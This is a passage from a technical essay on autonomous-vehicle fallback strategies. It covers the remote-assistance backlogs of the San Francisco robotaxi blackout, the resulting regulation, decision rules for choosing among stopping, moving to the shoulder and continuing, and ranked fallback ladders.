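Suppose remote helpers can clear 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. The backlog grows by five cars a minute and reaches 275 after 55 minutes, roughly the time between the surge and Waymo's suspension of service. If the helpers take requests in order, the newest car waits 275 ÷ 20, or about 14 minutes. Although demand exceeds capacity by only a quarter, each further minute of the surge adds 15 seconds to the wait for new requests.

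In a fleet of fixed size, the backlog would eventually level off because waiting cars make no new requests. With 829 cars and these rates, it would level off at about 166 waiting cars and an eight-minute wait. This is not reassuring, because the queue stops growing only once a fifth of the fleet is standing still.

The backlog also continues after requests slow down. If requests fell to ten a minute after those 55 minutes, the helpers would still need almost half an hour to clear the 275 cars. San Francisco received most of its reports of trouble with robotaxis between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. A backlog that cleared slowly would produce that pattern, though the evening traffic and the continuing power cut may also have contributed.

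The backlog can change which fallback is safer for a single car. With the hazard rates used for the motorway, a 14-minute wait carries a risk of 0.014 if the car stays in the lane and 0.0034 if it moves to the shoulder. A designer who tested the car on quiet days, when answers arrived within a minute, would have chosen the lane. The car could choose better if the control centre sent it the current waiting time, which the centre should be able to estimate.

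Each request also delays the cars behind it in the queue. When helpers clear 20 requests a minute, one unnecessary request at the head of the queue adds three seconds to the wait of every car behind it. With 275 cars behind, the extra standing time totals nearly 14 minutes. A car that estimates only its own risk ignores this delay, so it will ask for confirmation too often during a surge.

Smith suspects that poor handling of the queue can make delays worse than the shortage of helpers alone would. Pictures from that evening show some robotaxis blocking others. If the car at the front of a jam is 200th in the queue, answering the cars behind it first achieves nothing. Helpers then need to treat the jam as one problem, but a system that handles every car independently sends them to the wrong car. He also says a power cut could take down the mobile network, and then no requests would get through.

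Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights, so that staff can react sooner. The company can also now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. In the illustration, reducing requests would help more than reacting sooner. Cutting them by a quarter would bring them from 25 a minute to just under 19, and the backlog would stop growing.

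### Harm to people outside the car

On a city street, the collision part of h may be small, but a stationary car can still do harm by being in the way. In SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's transport agency, writing also for the fire, police and emergency departments, describes what happened during the blackout:

- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
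- A car fully blocked a street near a working fire and held up a fire unit. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city had first told operators to avoid the area.
- Stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents, one of which cost a vehicle 41 minutes.
- Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, and one of them stayed on the line for 53 minutes.

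The city counted 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, against six on the previous Saturday. It thinks the true number was higher, because staff put their main duties before paperwork. It also admits that staff did not create the records to evaluate robotaxis, and that it often cannot separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars by hand, while the city documented at least four. The city had no access to Waymo's detailed data on where the cars stopped and for how long, which the company treats as confidential.

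The harm from blocking other people grows faster than the length of the stop. Suppose an emergency vehicle needs a particular lane once every 100 minutes on average and cannot get round a car standing in it. The expected delay is just over a second if the car stands there for two minutes, and about 59 seconds if it stands there for 14. A stop seven times as long causes 49 times the expected delay, because it blocks more emergency vehicles and holds each of them up for longer. The simple product hT leaves this out, so it understates the harm a backlog does to other people.

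In a letter to developers of driverless systems on 8 July 2026, the federal regulator, NHTSA (2026), described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency rejected the defence that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the inability to deal with them a functional insufficiency. It summoned the developers to meetings by the end of the month and said it would use its enforcement powers against those who did not address significant safety concerns. The letter set no numerical limit on how long a car may block anybody.

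GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) gives the full text of a California law that the governor approved on 30 September 2026 and that takes effect on 1 July 2028. If a car obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an emergency official asks for a technician to come to it, a court may impose a civil penalty on the operator of up to $10,000 per vehicle. The penalty for failing to send technicians immediately when the law requires it is up to $5,000 per violation. A city or county must bring the case, and the court must consider how serious the consequences were and whether the violation was isolated.

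The same law also addresses the queue of requests for remote help. Manufacturers will need enough communications capacity for the highest number of simultaneous remote sessions they identify in their planning. They must also have enough staff to respond immediately to every request, unless a wider telecoms failure outside the company's control cuts the cars off. In the earlier illustration, helpers would have to handle 25 requests a minute if that many could arrive. The communications requirement is based on the company's own estimate of peak demand, so its effectiveness depends heavily on how honest that estimate is.

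The 30-minute limit is a poor measure of harm. Someone on the ambulance crew's side first called Waymo at 5:28 pm, so under the new law the limit would have expired at 5:58 at the earliest. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 and lost 40 minutes could have been free by then, and the larger penalty might never have applied. But a limit measured from a request for help gives an operator no reason to make a car move as hastily as the Cruise robotaxi did, because it leaves time for somebody to look under the car first.

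Penalties for blocking could still push designers towards more movement. An operator can reduce its exposure to them by adding helpers and technicians, which shortens T, or by programming cars to clear the lane sooner, which raises G. Only the first is clearly an improvement, but a company that counts fines and complaints and has no estimate of G will tend to choose the second because it is cheaper.

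### Leaving the stopped state

Most guidance covers the car only until it stops. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for what happens next in the European Union, German, Swiss or American requirements they examined, or in the main standards. EU rules let a fully automated car leave its minimal risk condition only after self-checks or an operator has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. If the cause remains, the rules give no procedure for removing the car.

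A remote operator then has three choices: leave the car where it is, return it to normal traffic, or let it limp to a better place at reduced performance. The choice depends as much on why the car stopped as on where it stopped. If heavy rain stopped the car and has since passed, the car may be fit to drive, though rain could stop it again a kilometre later. If a component failed, the car may be able to limp to the next exit but not resume its trip. Even a car in perfect order may be safer staying on the shoulder than pulling out into fast traffic.

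The last point is easy to check for the motorway car. Suppose it starts from a standstill on the shoulder, moves straight into the lane and accelerates at 2 m/s² to 25 m/s. This takes 12.5 seconds, during which a vehicle behind at a steady 25 m/s gains 156 m on it. The car therefore needs an initial gap of about 206 m to finish with a two-second headway. The rear sensors in the Keio study had a reliable range of 80 m, so a car with those sensors could not confirm the gap.

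If the car first accelerates along the shoulder to 15 m/s, which takes 56 m, the vehicle behind gains only 25 m after the merge and a gap of 75 m is enough. L therefore depends heavily on the length of clear shoulder ahead, and the car should consider that length before choosing where to stop.

A car stopped in the live lane has no such run-up, so it has to accelerate from a standstill in front of approaching traffic unless a queue or a closed lane protects it. If driving off from the lane carries 0.001 more risk than driving off from the shoulder, moving to the shoulder lowers the total risk for stops longer than 1.1 minutes, instead of 2.2.

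Kröger and Brettin used trees of yes-or-no questions to trace what might follow five different causes of a stop. The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. Many of the branches ended with the car returning to the road for a while, sometimes with part of its driving system still defective. The method gives no probabilities, so it can't be used to estimate how common such endings would be, but it does show how much the operator has to judge. The operator usually relies mainly on information from the car, including its sensors, so if dirty cameras caused the stop, the operator may be viewing the road through those same cameras.

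García and colleagues want the car to keep reassessing whether to stay, for instance if the weather gets worse. Each reassessment must redo the break-even calculation using the remaining wait. Time already spent in the lane matters only as evidence about how long help will take.

This can make a mixed plan better than either simple one. In the earlier case, nine waits in ten last one minute and the tenth lasts 30. The average risk is 0.0039 if the car stays in the lane throughout and about 0.0024 if it moves to the shoulder at once. If it waits in the lane for one minute and moves only if no help has come, the average risk falls to about 0.0015. This mixed plan is still less risky than moving at once even if setting off from a standstill is five times as risky as the original move.

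The car may not be allowed to do this alone. According to Kröger and Brettin, ISO's standard for stops in the lane requires human interaction before a car resumes operation after reaching a minimal risk condition. In Switzerland, only a driver on the spot may move the car if the driving system cannot. These rules are sensible precautions against a repeat of the Cruise crash, but they make moving the car depend on the people who are hardest to reach in a surge. A car that stops in a live lane during a blackout may then be unable to reach the shoulder. A designer who relies on the mixed plan has to treat the first minute as a pause within the manoeuvre, and get a regulator to agree.

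The estimate so far covers a single stop, but judging a whole design also requires knowing how often stops happen. According to Kröger and Brettin's summary, *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) proposes that whether a stopped state is acceptable depends on how often cars resort to it, how risky the position is and how quickly somebody resolves it. In the notation used here, the risk per hour of driving is the number of stops per hour multiplied by (G + hT + L), and faster resolution means a smaller T.

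Measuring risk per hour of driving instead of per stop can change which design looks better. Suppose one car stops in its lane once every 100 hours and gets help within a minute, while another stops on the shoulder once every 1,000 hours and waits an hour. With the figures in the table, the in-lane design has one eighth of the risk per stop. But it stops ten times as often, so its risk per hour of driving is slightly higher, at 0.00001 compared with 0.000008.

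The blackout affected both the frequency and the duration of stops. If all 829 Waymo vehicles had been driving in the area for the full 11 hours, they would have averaged one stop of at least two minutes per 5.7 hours of driving. They were there for only part of that time, so the true rate was higher, though it includes stops in ordinary congestion. If stops become ten times as frequent and each lasts 14 times as long, the waiting part of the risk per hour rises 140-fold. An operator who multiplies the yearly average frequency by the yearly average duration will miss almost all of that increase.

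## Choosing between expected risk, worst case and the rules in between

The break-even time is 2.2 minutes if the motorway car's side sensors work and 22 minutes if they are blind. If the car cannot determine which is true, it needs a decision rule to choose an option based on the harm each could do in different states of the world. Sensible rules can lead to different choices, even with only three options and three states.

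In state A, the road is clear. In B, there is an undetected queue ahead. In C, there is an undetected car alongside, on the shoulder side. The world model gives these states probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The harm scores in the table are invented, on a scale of 0 to 100. Each score covers the manoeuvre, the wait and the departure, and is averaged over chance events within the state, such as whether the driver behind is paying attention.

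| Option | A: road clear (0.90) | B: unseen queue ahead (0.05) | C: unseen car alongside (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Move to the shoulder | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Continue slowly to the exit | 2 | 90 | 20 |

Stopping does 40 points of harm on a clear road, assuming a long wait for help while traffic arrives at full speed. A queue ahead lowers this to 30, since the traffic behind has to slow down anyway. Stopping isn't the best option in any of the three states, but it never does more than 40 points of harm.

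### Five rules, three answers

Let H(a, s) be the harm of option a in state s, and p(s) the probability of s. Each rule scores every option, and the car takes the one with the lowest score.

| Rule | Score of option a | Stop | Shoulder | Continue | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected risk | Σ p(s) H(a, s), summed over s | 39 | 7.5 | 7.3 | Continue |
| Worst case | max over s of H(a, s) | 40 | 50 | 90 | Stop |
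| Minimax regret | max over s of [H(a, s) − min over b of H(b, s)] | 38 | 30 | 80 | Shoulder |
| Conditional value at risk, α = 10% | (1/α) ∫ VaR(a, u) du, for u from 0 to α | 40 | 30 | 55 | Shoulder |
| Distributionally robust, B from 2% to 15% | max over p in P of Σ p(s) H(a, s) | 39.3 | 8.0 | 16.1 | Shoulder |

Expected risk weights each harm by its probability. For the shoulder, this gives 0.90 × 5 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × 50 = 7.5.

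The worst-case rule ignores the probabilities and compares the largest number in each row. It goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945) treated a statistical decision as a game against nature. Wald did not think nature was hostile. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, quotes his later explanation that, since nature's choice is unknown, it is reasonable to behave "as if Nature wanted to maximize the risk". He recommended the rule when the states have no probabilities or nobody knows them. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949), Wald proved that a solution of this kind exists under fairly weak conditions.

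An option's regret is how much more harm it does than the best option for the true state would have done. The lowest harms in the three states are 2, 10 and 20, so the shoulder's regrets are 3, 0 and 30. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Savage (1972) defines regret this way in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, but calls it "loss". He thought the word "regret" misleading because the decision maker may never learn which choice was better.

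Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average harm in the worst share α of cases. For the shoulder, the worst tenth of cases is half C, at 50 points, and half B, at 10, so the average is 30. In the formula, VaR(a, u) is the value at risk, the smallest level of harm that option a exceeds with probability at most u.

The distributionally robust rule scores each option by its expected risk under the least favourable distribution in a set P of plausible ones. In the table, the probability of C is fixed at 5%, that of B (a queue) ranges from 2% to 15%, and A has the remaining probability. The least favourable probability of a queue is 15% for the shoulder and for continuing, but 2% for the stop, because stopping does less harm if there is a queue.

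### What a measure of risk should satisfy

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask which ways of scoring risk are reasonable at all. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot may cause. The size of the deposit is the robot's risk, and they propose six axioms for it:

1. Monotonicity. If one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
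2. Translation invariance. A certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that cost.
3. Positive homogeneity. Doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
4. Subadditivity. Two robots together need no larger a deposit than the sum of their separate ones.
5. Comonotone additivity. If two costs always rise and fall together, their deposits simply add up.
6. Law invariance. Two tasks with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit.

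Two popular measures of risk fail. The first, the mean cost plus its variance, can favor a controller that is never cheaper and sometimes more expensive. Suppose four outcomes are equally likely, and controller A costs 1, 2, 3 and 4 in them while controller B costs 2, 2, 3 and 4. A scores 3.75 and B scores 3.44, so a robot minimizing this measure would choose B, even though A never costs more. The second, value at risk, violates subadditivity, which means that the risk it assigns to the sum of two costs can exceed the sum of their separate risks.

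The motorway table shows why value at risk is dangerous. At the 10% level, continuing scores only 2, because it does more than 2 points of harm in no more than 10% of cases. The score would still be 2 if hitting the queue did 9 million points of harm instead of 90. A limit on the probability of a crash has the same flaw if crashes differ in severity. The Basel Committee of banking supervisors replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines in 2014.

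The axioms rule out some decision rules but do not determine the choice in the motorway case. Expected risk, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six axioms, yet each leads to a different option. Minimax regret does not fit the scheme, because an option's regret depends on the car's other options. The axioms also require every cost to be expressed in money, so somebody has to set a monetary value for injuries and deaths.

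For the motorway car, Majumdar and Pavone's more useful contribution is a theorem taken from finance, which shows that any measure satisfying the first four axioms equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. Three of the other rules are therefore versions of the distributionally robust one. The result is expected risk if the set contains a single distribution, and the worst case if it contains every distribution. For CVaR at 10%, the set allows each state up to ten times its probability in the model, as long as the probabilities still sum to one. If the car continues, the probabilities of B and C can then rise to 0.5 each, which gives the 55 in the table (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20).

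This gives engineers a practical way to choose α. If they think the model's estimate of a danger could be too low by a factor of ten, they should average over the worst tenth of cases. The exact figure matters little here, because CVaR picks the shoulder for any α from about 7% to 93%. It picks the stop below that range and continuing above it.

CVaR can give inconsistent answers when the car decides more than once. Suppose the designers accept an option only if the average harm over the worst half of cases is at most 10 points. The car will soon look again and find itself in one of two equally likely situations. In one, the option certainly does 10 points of harm. In the other, it has a one-in-four chance of doing 20 and otherwise does none. The average over the worst half is exactly 10 in both situations, so the car would accept the option whatever it saw. But before the car looks, the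 average over the worst half of all the possible cases is 12.5, so it rejects the option.

Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the measure one step at a time, working back from the end. The car would first score each later situation, at 10 points, and then score the present from those results, which also gives 10. Any plan that includes a pause, such as waiting in the lane for a minute before moving, needs to be scored this way. They concede that the final number is harder to interpret than an average over the worst cases.

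### Probabilities from a model nobody trusts

Expected risk is calculated from the world model's probabilities, but the car started its fallback because that model is no longer reliable. In the table, continuing has the lower expected risk, at 7.3 against 7.5 for the shoulder. With C fixed at 5%, the shoulder becomes the better choice once the probability of a queue exceeds about 5.2%, and a perception system with a suspected fault cannot distinguish 5.0% from 5.3%.

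However, moving to the shoulder is only 0.2 points worse on average than continuing if the model is right about the queue, while continuing is 8.1 points worse if the true chance of a queue is 15%. The distributionally robust rule picks the shoulder because doing so adds little average loss if the model is right and protects against a much larger loss from an error in the model.

A defender of expected risk can reply that the probabilities should reflect the engineer's distrust of the model. On Savage's view, a probability measures a person's confidence in a proposition, so an engineer who doubts the model should not use its 5%. Suppose the engineer thinks there is an 80% chance that this figure is sound and a 20% chance that the perception is faulty, and that a queue has a probability of 30% if the perception is faulty. The overall probability of a queue is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30,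 or 10%. With C still at 5%, the shoulder scores 7.75 and continuing scores 11.7, so expected risk also picks the shoulder.

This reply is correct, but someone has to supply the 20% and the 30%. Savage himself admitted that "an aura of vagueness" surrounds many judgements of this kind. An engineer may find a range of 2% to 15% easier to defend than a single figure of 10%. The exact ends of the range matter little in this case, because if C stays at 5%, the robust rule picks the shoulder for any upper limit on B above 5.2%.

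If the same spray may have covered the side sensors, C needs a range too, rather than a fixed 5%. With B at up to 15%, the robust rule chooses continuing again once the probability of a car alongside may be as high as 35%. Whether a wider range of probabilities favours continuing, the shoulder or the stop therefore depends on which danger the engineers are unsure about.

Majumdar and Pavone criticise averages for a different reason. They doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that a car does not crash on average. This is a little unfair to expected risk, which counts every crash in proportion to its harm and probability. Their better point is that designers who want more caution tend to increase the penalties for bad outcomes until the robot behaves as they like, and then nobody can say what the penalties mean.

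Choosing by expected risk also limits total harm across a fleet, which the single-car table does not show. If an operator's cars make 100,000 such choices a year, total harm will be close to 100,000 times the average, provided the dangers do not strike many cars at once. A rule with a higher average will therefore cause more total harm, even if it looks reassuring in a single case. This assumption fails when a storm or power cut affects the whole fleet.

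### Which states the worst case includes

The worst-case rule doesn't use probabilities, so bad ones can't distort it, but its answer depends heavily on the uncertainty set, the collection of states that the car treats as possible. With all three states in the set, the rule picks the stop. Without C, the worst cases for the stop, the shoulder and continuing are 40, 10 and 90, so it picks the shoulder. Without B, they are 40, 50 and 20, so it picks continuing.

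Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing the states. It uses past data to build a set that contains the true state in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that an agent that knows only such a set and wants a high-probability limit on harm should apply the worst-case rule within it. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) shows that the best limit available this way equals the value at risk. In the motorway table, leaving out either B or C excludes exactly 5% of the probability. Leaving out C gives the lower limit, so the car moves to the shoulder, with 95% assurance that the harm will be no more than 10 points.

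The assurance covers only the states in the set. If the true state is C, which is outside the set, moving to the shoulder does 50 points of harm, and the method leaves this harm out, as value at risk does. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that these sets carry no quantitative assessment of risk. The coverage also holds on average over cases that resemble the past data, but a fallback often starts because the present case doesn't resemble them. A designer can run the same worst-case search inside a learned world model, but then the states also come from the model that is in doubt.

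A second objection is that the worst-case rule can lead someone to ignore evidence. Savage imagines a man who suspects that his ladder is defective. A new one costs 1 unit. If he uses the old one, he gains 1 if it is sound and suffers an injury equivalent to a loss of 10 if it is not. Suppose he can test it for free and the test is wrong once in 20 times. If he follows the test and the ladder is defective, his average loss is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.45. His loss from replacing the ladder is never more than 1, so under the worst-case rule he replaces it whatever the test shows.

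Under minimax regret he would follow the test, because his largest regret is then 0.45, against 2 for always discarding the ladder and 9 for always using it. The motorway car has the same problem with the worst-case rule as the man does. If a radar check lowers the chance of another car alongside from 5% to 0.01%, the car would still stop under that rule, because only a check that ruled out another car entirely could change the choice. Savage thought it absurd to ignore information in this way and preferred minimax regret. But *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) reports Parmigiani's suggestion that minimax regret can also lead people to ignore extensive information. Savage's example shows that minimax regret does better in the ladder case, but it would be risky to generalise from that.

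The worst-case rule can also fail to distinguish between the options. If we add a state D, in which a lorry with failed brakes is about to hit the car and every option does 100 points of harm, all three worst cases become 100. Expected risk barely changes if D is improbable, and the regret in D is zero for every option. A defender of the worst-case rule can drop any state in which the choice makes no difference, or break the tie using the next-worst state. Both fixes work only when the harms are exactly equal. If stopping did 99 points of harm in D and the other options did 100, this one remote possibility would decide what the car does on every motorway.

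Finally, the worst-case rule can favour inaction. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal was never to crash would stay in the garage. For the car on the motorway, the nearest equivalent is stopping. Stopping instead of moving to the shoulder lowers the greatest possible harm from 50 to 40 but raises the average harm from 7.5 to 39. Under expected risk, stopping would be the best option only if the probability of a clear road were about 20% or lower, so an engineer who accepts the stop is acting as though the road were probably not clear.

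Pessimists can answer that they claim nothing about probabilities. They want a limit on harm that holds even if the model is badly wrong, and they accept a high average harm to get it. This answer is strongest when the limit adds little to the average. Moving to the shoulder instead of continuing lowers the greatest harm from 90 to 50 and raises average harm by 0.2 points, which few people would refuse. Stopping instead of moving to the shoulder raises average harm by more than 150 times as much and lowers the greatest harm by only a quarter as much.

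### How an unused option can change the choice

Minimax regret compares each option with the best one in each possible state, so adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose the car could also swerve into the next lane, away from the shoulder, with harms of 60, 60 and 5. The lowest harm in C falls from 20 to 5, which raises the shoulder's largest regret from 30 to 45. The stop's largest regret is still 38, and the swerve's is 58. The rule now picks the stop instead of the shoulder, even though it ranks the added option last.

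Savage credits this objection to the statistician Chernoff and compares the behaviour to a shopper switching from chicken to duck on learning that the butcher also has goose. The problem matters to car makers because two cars with the same sensors and the same harms could choose different fallbacks if only one has an emergency swerve in its software. Removing options that are worse in every state would not help, because the swerve is the best option in C.

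Savage replies that minimax regret is only a rule of thumb for cases where people cannot agree on, or even state, the probabilities needed to identify the best option. Giocoli recounts that Savage also argued in 1951 that a group whose members hold different beliefs can use the rule as a compromise, because it keeps the largest sacrifice by any member small. The reversal is less strange on this interpretation, since a group that learns of a new possibility may reasonably settle on a different compromise.

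A car whose sensors disagree is in a similar position. Suppose the camera shows a clear road, the radar a queue of traffic and the side sensor a car alongside. Minimax regret compares each action with the best action under each reading, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. A group of people may have to respect each member's view, but a car doesn't have to give weight to every sensor. If engineers know that one sensor is more reliable, they should use that knowledge, which minimax regret ignores.

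Savage later lost faith in the rule, and his preface to the 1972 edition lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics of his day. His earlier account is still useful: the rule tends to be acceptable when the largest possible regret of the action it picks is small compared with what other serious options risk in believable states. By that standard, the motorway table is a weak case for the rule, because the shoulder's largest regret of 30 is well below the 80 for continuing but not far below the 38 for stopping.

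### Pessimism with somebody to ask

The most developed defence of pessimism concerns agents that must avoid disasters nobody has thought to describe. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that learns to collect reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Unlike the motorway car with its three states, this agent considers a very large, possibly infinite set of complete world models. It also has a mentor, a person or trusted controller that can choose an action for it.

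At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the probability of each world model using everything it has observed.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95.
3. It finds the plan whose lowest expected reward among those models is highest.
4. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would achieve. If that beats its own plan by more than a random margin, or if its own plan could be worth nothing, it lets the mentor act.

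With this design, Cohen and Hutter answer two of the objections to worst-case thinking. The agent leaves out the least probable models, so a remote possibility does not automatically decide the choice. When every option could be catastrophic, the agent asks for help instead of giving no answer. They also cite earlier experiments in which Gaskett found that pessimism without such a limit did more harm than good.

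They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while the probability that it asks the mentor for help falls towards zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, even one that nobody has described in advance, some world model matches the truth until the event occurs and then gives zero reward for ever. No observation made before the event can rule this model out. If β is high enough to keep the model in the set, any plan that causes the event could be worth nothing, so the agent either avoids the event or leaves the decision to the mentor.

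The agent is guaranteed to respect every such precedent with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the initial probability of that pessimistic model. If w is 0.001, a β of 0.9999 gives at least 90%, but a β of 0.99 gives no guarantee, even though the agent then considers 99% of the probability. The decision in the three-state table is also sensitive to β. At β = 0.85 the set contains only A and the car continues, while at β = 0.96 it contains all three states and the car stops.

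The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models and that the event is not too complex for those models to represent. The agent is generally impossible to compute in practice. The results on performance and on asking apply to the long run and put no limit on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level. Cohen and Hutter accept these limits and present the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

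The mentor is the harder problem for a fallback, because the theory assumes the mentor acts at once. Remote staff like Cruise's need several seconds to connect, which is too slow on a motorway. If the car has never driven with this particular fault, any of its three options might count as unprecedented, in which case a very pessimistic car would ask for help that cannot arrive in time. A robotaxi stopped at a dark junction can wait for an answer, but the San Francisco blackout showed the problem with hundreds of cars asking together. The proof that a single agent asks less often over its lifetime does not limit how many agents ask in the same hour.

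Engineers can consult the mentor earlier, by putting the question to a panel of drivers and safety experts in simulation before the car leaves the depot and storing their answers. This keeps the sensible part of the theory, avoiding novel actions unless someone trustworthy has approved them, without depending on a telephone link while the car is travelling at 25 m/s.

### When each rule fits

Expected risk is a suitable rule when the probabilities come from a source that the fault cannot have affected. For example, spray on today's camera does not alter fleet records of how often vehicles stand on a particular shoulder. The possible harms must also not include rare extremes far above the average, unless the operator has enough separate cases for those extremes to average out. When two options score as closely as 7.3 and 7.5, the car should treat them as tied and use another rule to choose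 between them.

The worst-case rule works well where engineers can put firm limits on what may go wrong. Majumdar and Pavone consider it justified for low-level control, such as keeping a vehicle on its planned path despite wind and small steering errors. It also suits a slow urban shuttle, where the worst harm from stopping is smaller than on a motorway. If stopping never does more than 5 points of harm in any believable state, a designer gains little from estimating how likely those states are.

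Minimax regret suits cases where the list of options is short and fixed and people cannot agree on probabilities. The designers should publish the list with the result, since the choice depends on which options are listed. They should also check Savage's condition that the largest regret is small.

CVaR is useful when the engineers trust the model to identify the dangers but suspect it understates them all by a similar factor. If they doubt one probability much more than the others, the distributionally robust rule is better, because they can widen the range for that probability alone. This rule suits the motorway car because its failed forward perception makes the probability of a queue very uncertain, while its working side sensors still support a fairly narrow range for the probability of a car alongside.

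A designer can also combine rules. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses one cost function to minimize total risk, spread risk evenly among road users, and minimize the greatest possible harm. Someone has to choose the weights, but a wide range of them may lead to the same action. The motorway car, for example, picks the shoulder whenever the worst case gets between 0.5% and 76% of the weight and expected risk gets the rest.

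Designers should check their harm estimates before debating which rule to use, because a better estimate of the wait for help can do more to settle the choice than a better rule. If help always arrived within a minute and stopping on a clear road did 3 points of harm instead of 40, stopping would be the best choice under expected risk, worst case and minimax regret.

They should also look for an option that gathers information. Savage thought that minimax rules are often acceptable in practice because an easy observation can make the largest regret small. The motorway car could brake in its lane, check the shoulder at closer range and only then decide whether to move across. Suppose this does 8, 15 and 25 points of harm in the three states. Its largest regret is 6, its worst case is 25 and its average over the worst tenth is 20, so it is the best option under all three of those rules. Continuing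 still has the lowest expected risk, at 7.3 against 9.2 for looking first. As long as C stays at 5%, looking first never has the lowest expected risk, because moving to the shoulder at once does less harm on average whatever the chance of a queue. If B can be as high as 15%, the best option under the distributionally robust rule is moving to the shoulder at once when C is 5%, and looking first when C could be higher than about 12%.

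## Arranging fallbacks in a ranked order

Applying any of these rules takes time. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) timed a robot's onboard computer as it scored 16 possible actions with a learned world model. A typical decision took 590 ms, in which the motorway car would travel about 15 m. Checking the actions against fixed physical limits took 14 ms, in which the car would travel about 35 cm.

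Designers can avoid most of this delay by comparing the options in advance and giving the agent a fallback ladder, a list of fallbacks in a fixed order. The agent takes the first one whose conditions hold.

A fixed order also makes the agent more predictable. If a car compares scores as close as the 7.3 and 7.5 in the three-state table, a tiny change in one probability can switch its choice between the exit and the shoulder. With a ladder, its choice changes only when a condition does. Remote staff and police can learn what to expect, and investigators can work out why the car acted as it did. Engineers can also test it more easily, because they can list every combination of conditions and look up the result.

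Predictable behaviour can still be wrong. The Cruise robotaxi followed its fixed rule for a side impact, but there had been no side impact.

### How a ladder runs

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) describes a ranked set of fallbacks for automated cars. It is part of an "arbitration graph", a tree of behaviours such as following the lane, changing lane and parking. Each behaviour has one condition for starting and another for continuing. The car can start a lane change to the left only if there is a lane there that it may legally use and it has enough distance to the vehicles in that lane. It can continue only while it is still changing lanes and the new lane stays clear.

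The software repeats the same cycle as the car drives:

1. It keeps only the behaviours whose conditions hold.
2. It sorts them, for example by a fixed priority or by estimated cost.
3. It computes a path for the first behaviour and passes that path to a separate verifier.
4. If the path passes, the car follows it. If not, the software tries the next behaviour.

The verifier checks that the path respects the car's physical limits and the traffic rules. Each behaviour must also supply a second, fail-safe path that avoids everywhere other vehicles could reach under worst-case assumptions. The car can follow a plan based on optimistic assumptions only while this fail-safe path is available.

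The car has three fallbacks, ranked below its normal behaviours. It first tries to continue its last manoeuvre, which covers brief faults such as the planner failing to produce a valid path for one time step. If the old path is no longer suitable or safe, the car takes the fail-safe path. If the assumptions behind that path have also failed, it makes an emergency stop.

The emergency stop, the last fallback, does not go through the verifier, because if every fallback could fail a check, the car might have no action left. Spieker and colleagues therefore want the last fallback to be simple, deterministic and independent of any knowledge of the surroundings. The drawback is that nothing checks whether stopping is safe at that moment.

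They illustrate this with the arcade game Pac-Man. A bug prevents Pac-Man from heading for the nearest dots, and a random move would run him into a wall, so he stays where he is. This is what they call a safe state only because the ghosts are far away. Stopping would be less safe for a car on a motorway, which usually has traffic much closer behind it.

In a driving simulation, the researchers deliberately made the starting condition for a lane change too lax. Without the verifier, the car chose to change lanes at 1.9 s and collided with a faster vehicle at 5.3 s. With the verifier, it rejected the lane change, slowed down in its own lane and let the other vehicle pass. This is good evidence for a check separate from the starting condition, though it comes from one handmade scenario. The car needed none of the three fallbacks in that run, so the result does not support their order. The verifier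 has to predict where other vehicles might go, which it cannot do for a vehicle the sensors have missed. The researchers accept that safety now depends mainly on the verifier's assumptions.

A ladder also needs a rule against switching back and forth. Suppose the motorway car moves to the shoulder only if the expected wait for help is longer than the break-even time of 2.2 minutes, and the control centre's estimate varies between 2.1 and 2.3. The car could repeatedly start to cross and turn back, spending most of its time straddling the line. Separate conditions for starting and continuing prevent this. The car starts to move over only if the expected wait is long enough, but once it is crossing, it stops only for an obstacle on the shoulder.

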